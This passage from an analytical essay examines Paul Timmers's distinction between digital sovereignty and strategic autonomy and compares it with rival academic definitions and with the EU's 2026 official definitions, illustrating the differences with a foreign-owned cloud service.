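Under the fourth approach, countries jointly build or protect something that none of them could secure alone. Timmers's examples are the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which curbed the gases that destroy the ozone layer, and ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names. Each country gives up exclusive control of the shared asset. In return, he argues, it can save its scarce resources for what it can't share, such as its armed forces and courts.

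International cooperation is harder on cybersecurity than on the ozone layer, because many states benefit from breaking into each other's networks, while no state wanted a hole in the ozone layer. Timmers acknowledged in 2019 that measures to build trust in cybersecurity seemed to work only where little autonomy was at stake, as in the fight against online child abuse. He also warned that states could covertly capture the international bodies in charge.

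### Three fallacies

Timmers names three fallacies in the debate, one of which is equating strategic autonomy with autarky, and therefore with protectionism. Autarky is the rarest of the four approaches, and protecting an industry can strengthen or weaken autonomy.

Another misconception is that "we can have it all". Strong independence in chips, cloud, networks, AI, green industry and medicines would cost far more than most countries can afford. EU Cyber Direct's *Debunking strategic autonomy* therefore calls strategic autonomy "the art of being strategically selective".

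The third is "let's take back control", the Brexit slogan. Timmers follows the journalist Martin Wolf, who objected that nobody can take back what they never had. Timmers thinks Europe's real options in cloud services are to build an industry that can compete with the big foreign providers, to sell AI and trust services on top of theirs and remain dependent on the US, or to develop edge cloud, a decentralised alternative. Selling services on top already looked weaker by 2024, when the TNO authors found the American providers expanding rapidly into AI and security themselves.

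Wolf's objection works well for cloud but less well for some other technologies. European makers of telecoms equipment were stronger before they lost ground to Huawei and ZTE, and Kuka was once German-owned. In those cases "take back" describes the task accurately, although the task may not be worth the money.

### Full cybersecurity sovereignty in ten years

For the TNO study, Timmers and his co-authors interviewed 18 experts, including some from government, the army, business and universities, and combined their answers with the literature and their own analysis. All the experts wanted the Netherlands and the EU to have more "cybersecurity sovereignty", by which the authors mean strategic autonomy in cybersecurity, but they disagreed about how much. Some wanted full sovereignty for the EU because they considered partial control an unacceptable risk. Others thought full sovereignty was undesirable,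 because the benefits of open trade outweigh the remaining damage, or unfeasible, because Europe has irrevocably lost some areas.

The authors recommend full cybersecurity sovereignty within ten years, in partnership with politically trusted countries. They say both camps agree on this direction but disagree about whether the partners should include countries outside the EU, notably the US. This seems to conflict with their description of experts who thought full sovereignty unnecessary. The goal probably reflects the authors' judgement more than a consensus among the people they interviewed.

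The goal of "full" strategic autonomy is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 chapter, in which Timmers writes that strategic autonomy will often be only relative and partial. The two are compatible if "full" describes the partnership as a whole. The Netherlands would still depend on others, but only on countries it trusts. What the goal requires would then depend almost entirely on which countries belong. If the US counts as a trusted partner, Europe has already achieved most of the goal in cloud services without having built anything. If it doesn't, Europe has ten years to replace the providers that hold most of its market. The proposal leaves membership to politics, which is understandable, but the goal is too vague to plan for until somebody decides who belongs.

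Timing is also a problem. The authors rank risks by multiplying probability by harm, and would start with the core of government and the most critical infrastructure, leaving social media and education until last. But they also estimate that Europe has at most a few years to develop autonomy in AI and edge cloud, compared with perhaps five for 6G and ten for quantum technology. A ten-year plan could therefore finish well after the opportunity in AI has passed.

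### EuroStack and the strategic autonomy test

Bria, Timmers and colleagues (2025), in *EuroStack*, applied the same thinking to digital technology as a whole. They estimate that Europe imports over 80% of its digital infrastructure and technologies, and propose a common industrial strategy to reduce this. The plan would cost about €300 billion over ten years, or less than 0.2% of the EU's economic output each year. At that cost, it is not clearly a case of "we can have it all", though it could become one if every member state wanted a share of every technology. The 80% figure is a rough measure of Europe's lack of capacity, but a weaker measure of control, because it doesn't distinguish products that Europe could easily replace from those it couldn't.

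In a statement to the Dutch parliament on 13 February 2025, the day the EuroStack report appeared, Timmers made a more modest proposal for a "strategic autonomy test" of important policies and projects. Every EU proposal already had an impact assessment, but these did not then cover strategic autonomy. He suggested that the Netherlands take the lead. He and Dezeure had mentioned such a test in 2021 as a possible future step.

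The statement does not spell out what the test would ask, but the 2021 report has four questions about key technologies that could serve:

- Is the technology crucial?
- Are there alternatives, now or in the future?
- Does it belong to an organisation over which the country has too little control?
- Could other components, regulation or conditions for market access limit the risk?

In 2025, Timmers gave the example of a study of using Amazon's cloud for the Dutch internet domain, .nl. The domain is crucial and Amazon is subject to American law, but alternative providers exist, and a well-rehearsed backup elsewhere could limit the damage if the service failed. The test would probably not rule out such a move, but it would require those responsible to explain which risk they were accepting and why.

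The test is of little use if officials can skip it. Dutch ministries were already supposed to assess the risks of public cloud services, but had not done so for most of the important ones. Timmers's statement proposes a "comply or explain" rule for government purchasing, under which buyers choose European products or explain why they did not. Applying the same rule to the test might help, because a ministry that skipped it would at least have to justify that to parliament.

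## How Timmers's definition differs from other definitions of digital sovereignty

In his 2023 chapter, Timmers writes that people often "mistakenly" call strategic autonomy in digital matters "digital sovereignty", when they are discussing capabilities, capacities and control. But he has used the term this way himself, both before and after the chapter.

In October 2020, Timmers showed a slide that presented sovereignty as the objective and strategic autonomy as the means. On the next slide, headed "Reality check", he equated "digital sovereignty" with "digital strategic autonomy". A few months later, in their advice about the Dutch state, Moerel and Timmers gave digital sovereignty a much wider meaning that included the rule of law and democracy. The TNO study of 2024 returned to the narrow meaning. In it, Timmers and his colleagues also call strategic autonomy in cybersecurity "cybersecurity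 digital sovereignty", and they explain that this term comes from the larger TNO report on which they build. In February 2025, Timmers told the Dutch parliament, without this explanation, that digital sovereignty *is* strategic autonomy in the digital domain.

A concession to common usage explains most of this better than a change of mind, since Timmers would have had to change his mind several times. "Reality check" reads like a comment on how people talk, and the TNO publication states whose vocabulary it borrows. The 2025 statement is harder to excuse, because Timmers presents the equation as his own definition. He was writing a short text for politicians under the title "Digital sovereignty in central government", and probably preferred using their word to arguing about it. Even so, anyone who learned the term from this statement would make the mistake that the 2023 chapter warns about.

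Throughout these years Timmers treated sovereignty as the end and strategic autonomy as the means. He changed only whether "digital sovereignty" was an end or a means. Oddly, under the 2025 wording, digital sovereignty is a means even though sovereignty is an end.

### Control, authority, discourse and choice

Other authors start from different ideas than Timmers does. Roberts (2024) observes in *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence* that most definitions rest on some notion of control over digital technology. Roberts follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi in defining control as the ability to influence something, and to check and correct any deviation from that influence.

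Roberts uses contact tracing in 2020 as an example. Governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19, but Apple's and Google's systems did not work well together. In May the two companies released a common interface, designed to stop health authorities from building central databases of infections. Britain and Germany eventually accepted the companies' terms, while France rejected them and made its own app. If digital sovereignty is control, France kept more of it than Britain did, and Apple and Google had a great deal of it too.

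Roberts calls this way of thinking "normatively deficient", because it describes who has power without asking whether they should have it. He would define digital sovereignty as authority, meaning *legitimate* control, and he makes legitimacy depend on the consent of the people affected. They can give it through democratic procedures and mechanisms of accountability ("input"), or the control can earn it by serving public needs ("output"). He finds that the big technology companies have a lot of control over AI, little input legitimacy and a questionable amount of output legitimacy, so he calls them only "quasi-sovereigns". (Floridi, on whose work Roberts builds, also regards sovereignty as legitimate power, so he isn't a pure example of the control view.)

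Roberts's definition is the closest of the rival definitions to Timmers's, but under it a company could become sovereign over a technology by earning consent. Timmers's definition rules this out because a company has no citizens and states don't recognise it as a state. Roberts is also clearer than Timmers about legitimacy, because he asks whether control is morally acceptable and not just whether people accept it.

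Consent to technology is hard to establish, although Roberts thinks people can validly consent to control over a particular technology far more easily than to the state's right to use force. Roberts's view seems right for an app people can delete, but less so for a cloud service their hospital chose for them.

In *Digital sovereignty*, Pohle and Thiel (2020) study the term as a "discursive practice", looking at what politicians and others do by using it. They sort claims by whether the claimed self-determination belongs to states, companies or individuals. Governments that propose to keep data inside the country, for example, usually talk about foreign spies. Pohle and Thiel point out that these governments often have other motives, such as giving their own police easier access to the data and local internet companies more business. Timmers's definition does little to expose such motives,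 since it largely takes the aim of protecting sovereignty at face value. But a study of how people use the term can't help a minister judge whether the country depends too much on foreign software.

A study of 271 academic articles gives some support to Timmers's distinction between means and end. In *Digital Sovereignty*, Fratini, Hine and colleagues (2024) searched for articles on every country recognised by the UN and recorded how and why states pursue digital sovereignty, which is close to his distinction. They then built four models, called rights-based, market-oriented, centralisation and state-based. All four include improving national digital skills, stimulating innovation and securing infrastructure, but only one has fundamental rights among its goals. States with very different ends therefore use many of the same means, which is a good reason to distinguish between them.

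The study also complicates Timmers's scheme. In two of its models, digital self-sufficiency is itself a goal, while Timmers treats autarky as a means, and usually a poor one. Some governments may want self-sufficiency for its own sake. The evidence is uneven because the study reviewed only English-language articles, and its screening left 23 on China and none on the United States. It used other material to fill such gaps.

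More recent definitions mostly concern the ability to choose. The Berlin Declaration of November 2025, which all EU member states support, defines digital sovereignty as the ability of the EU and its member states "to act autonomously and to freely choose their own solutions", while benefiting from global partners when possible (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026), in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty*, define technological sovereignty as "the ability to make meaningful choices about the technologies we rely on". Alemanno (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*, writes of Europe's capacity to choose its dependencies and shape their terms.

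All of these are close to what Timmers calls strategic autonomy, which is also about deciding and acting. Bellanova (2022) had already described digital sovereignty as becoming "a form of strategic autonomy" in the journal *European Security*.

A country can have choice without capability, however. If it has no cloud industry, it might still choose freely among three foreign providers, as long as they compete and their governments don't interfere. Ballesteros and colleagues partly address this by distinguishing present sovereignty, which means securing existing technology, from future sovereignty, which means building what doesn't exist yet. They suggest that research funders impose a "virtual export restriction", which would require a team to show how its system could work without a key foreign chip or AI model. This would test what the team can do for itself, which is closer to Timmers's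 capabilities than to choice.

### The official definitions of 2026

The EU institutions have now adopted their own definitions. In January 2026, the European Parliament's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* defined European sovereignty as "the ability to build capacity, resilience and security". The EU would achieve this by cutting strategic dependencies, avoiding reliance on foreign actors and single providers, and protecting critical technologies. Parliament defined *technological* sovereignty separately, as "the capacity to design, develop and scale up digital technologies" that serve the economy's competitiveness, citizens' welfare and the EU's open strategic autonomy.

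In June 2026, the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* defined technological sovereignty as Europe's "ability to develop, control and scale" the critical technologies, infrastructure, services and data that support its economy, security and society. According to the Commission, Europe should also diversify its supply chains to depend less on others and resist foreign interference.

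Most of this fits into Timmers's three Cs, as the table shows.

| Timmers's category | European Parliament | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Design and develop digital technologies | Develop critical technologies |
| Capacities | Scale technologies up; build capacity | Scale technologies up |
| Control | Make autonomous decisions; avoid reliance on foreign actors | Control technologies, infrastructure, services and data |
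| End | Security, competitiveness, citizens' welfare, open strategic autonomy | A sound economy, security and society; freedom from foreign interference |
| Legitimacy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Commission's phrase "develop, control and scale" closely matches Timmers's capabilities, control and capacities. By Timmers's 2023 standard, the Commission has defined strategic autonomy under the name of sovereignty. Parliament departs further from Timmers. It lists strategic autonomy among the purposes of technological sovereignty, which reverses his view of strategic autonomy as a means to sovereignty.

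Neither institution's definition includes legitimacy. The Commission's definition would work just as well with "China" in place of "Europe". The omission may be harmless, though, because EU officials writing about chips can take the EU's elections and courts for granted. Timmers's definition of strategic autonomy at least includes democracy alongside economy and society, while the Commission's lists security instead of democracy.

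The Commission's definition leaves out legitimacy, even though its footnote cites a policy brief that includes it, *Open but Not Powerless* (2025), from the Commission's own Joint Research Centre. The brief defines digital sovereignty as a capacity for strategic independence that remains open to the world, and insists that sovereignty is also a matter of legitimacy and democratic accountability. It mentions a survey in which only 45% of citizens believed that the EU protects their rights online. For Timmers, such a figure is evidence about sovereignty itself, while Europe's share of chip production is evidence about the means of achieving it.

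Elsewhere in its resolution, Parliament uses the word in the older sense, insisting that the EU must remain sovereign in enforcing its laws. It condemns the American travel bans on four civil society leaders and on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped establish Europe's digital rules. In Timmers's terms, this dispute is about external legitimacy, because another state is penalising people over rules the EU made for its own territory. More chip factories might give Europe more leverage in such a dispute, but they wouldn't settle who has the right to make the rules.

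### A foreign-owned cloud under European law

Suppose a Dutch ministry stores its files with an American company. The servers are in the Netherlands, European staff run them, and the company follows EU data protection law. Its parent company must also obey American law, including a provision that lets US intelligence agencies demand data about non-Americans. Arrangements like this are common, since European providers have only 15% of the EU cloud market, according to the Commission.

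Applied to this service, the definitions seem to give quite different verdicts.

| Definition | Is the arrangement sovereign? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Control (Floridi's sense) | Partly | How far the ministry and regulators can check and correct what the company does |
| Legitimate authority (Roberts) | Possibly | Whether the people affected consented, through democratic oversight or because the service meets their needs |
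| Political discourse (Pohle and Thiel) | No verdict | The study would be of who calls the service "sovereign" and why |
| Ability to choose (Ballesteros and colleagues) | Yes, if the ministry can leave | The cost of switching and the quality of the alternatives |
| European Parliament | Mostly no | Reliance on a foreign actor, although EU law applies |
| European Commission | Mostly no | Europe did not develop the service and only partly controls it |
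| Timmers in 2023 | Perhaps, but with weak strategic autonomy | Legitimacy for sovereignty, the three Cs for autonomy |
| Timmers in 2025 | Mostly no | The three Cs alone |

The last two rows show that Timmers's shifting use of the term matters in practice. In his 2023 vocabulary, a ministry that encrypted its files and kept the keys might retain its authority over them while having hardly any autonomy in cloud services. In his 2025 vocabulary, the same ministry lacks digital sovereignty. A member of parliament who heard that might conclude that the Americans could already read the files, when the real problem was that the ministry would have no other provider to switch to if the price doubled.

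The verdicts become more similar if an American agency demands files that EU law forbids the company to hand over. The company then has to break one of the two laws, and its choice shows whose authority prevails. Parliament wants critical infrastructure to fall under EU jurisdiction and comply fully with EU law, and the service would meet that condition only until such a demand arrived. Timmers would also consider this a threat to sovereignty itself, however many skilled engineers the Netherlands had.

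### Thin sovereignty and thick autonomy

*Thin sovereignty, thick autonomy*, a Binding Hook essay available from Eesti Elu, starts from nearly the same complaint as Timmers, that the debate confuses authority with capability. It defines digital sovereignty as ultimate authority over digital infrastructure and data, and digital autonomy as the ability to keep digital functions going under stress. It argues that Europe should keep sovereignty "thin", limited to a few sensitive areas, and make autonomy "thick".

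The author would sort systems into three tiers. Classified systems and those that keep the government running in a crisis would need strict national or EU control. Hospitals, energy, finance and transport could use foreign services if the companies disclosed which foreign laws bound them and agreed to challenge foreign demands in court before complying. Routine administration would face few restrictions. This scheme is more useful than a single verdict on a whole service, because the Dutch ministry's cloud might be acceptable for canteen bookings but not for state secrets.

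The essay uses similar vocabulary to Timmers, but its theory is almost the reverse of his. It treats sovereignty as one tool for keeping society functioning, whereas Timmers treats sovereignty as the goal and resilience as a way to help secure it. The essay also sees sovereignty as a restriction on a country's options, while Timmers sees those options as means of achieving sovereignty.

The essay is persuasive about costs but less so about risk. It separates the danger of a foreign agency reading European data from operational dangers such as ransomware or service failure. A foreign government that ordered its companies to suspend service would cause both kinds of problem at once, and a company's contractual promise to go to court first would offer little protection if the court upheld the order.

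The essay's main example of sovereignty going too far, Denmark's restrictions on Google and Microsoft products in schools, is also weak. The author argues that the restrictions disrupted work without materially improving security, and "likely" made it harder to keep software up to date. But the author says the Danish authorities acted to protect children's data, so it seems unfair to judge the restrictions mainly by whether they improved cybersecurity.

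### Control on both sides of the line

Timmers's own distinction between means and end is unclear when it comes to control. In 2023 he described control as "the say we have" over capabilities, capacities, decisions and actions, and made it one of the three components of the means. In the 2025 statement, he defined sovereignty as *zeggenschap* (Dutch for "having a say") over the future of the Netherlands and Europe. If having a say is both the end and part of the means, the two are hard to separate.

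One reply is that the two kinds of say are over different things. A government can have a say over a chip factory without having much say over the country's future. This reply only partly works, because a government that gains control over enough factories, networks and data centres eventually has a good deal of control over the country's future too.

A better reply is that control alone is never enough for sovereignty. An occupying army may control every telephone exchange in a country without having any right to. Roberts treats control as the part of authority that lets a sovereign act, and legitimacy as what turns control into authority. If Timmers accepted this view, he could no longer treat strategic autonomy as purely a means. Skills and factories would still be means, but control would be both a means to sovereignty and a part of it, much as being able to walk is both a way to stay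 healthy and part of being healthy.

The 2025 definition leaves out legitimacy, which further blurs the line between sovereignty and control. Timmers hadn't abandoned the idea, though. Later in the same statement, he warns that dependence undermines citizens' trust, credibility abroad and political responsibility. The first two are everyday terms for internal and external legitimacy.

### Whether anyone can correct the word

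Even if the distinction is sound, Timmers may be too late to change how people use "digital sovereignty". In 2022 he co-wrote a research note on the overlapping terms in this debate and their "diverse interpretations" (Broeders, Csernatoni and colleagues, 2022, in *Digital sovereignty from narrative to policy*). The concerns behind these terms ranged from fundamental rights to military power. Since then the loose usage has spread from speeches to official texts.

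Vague terms can also be useful. Twenty-seven governments were able to sign the Berlin Declaration partly because the phrase "when possible" lets each decide how much to collaborate with foreign partners. A stricter definition might have forced them to settle that question first, and perhaps revealed that they disagreed.

Vagueness is a bigger problem in legislation. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require governments to carry out "sovereignty risk assessments" and to choose European alternatives where necessary. An official who takes sovereignty to mean authority would ask which courts can compel the provider and who answers to citizens if something goes wrong. An official who takes it to mean strategic autonomy would ask whether Europe has the engineers and data centres to replace the provider. These questions could lead to different purchases, so the act would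 need to specify which ones officials must answer.
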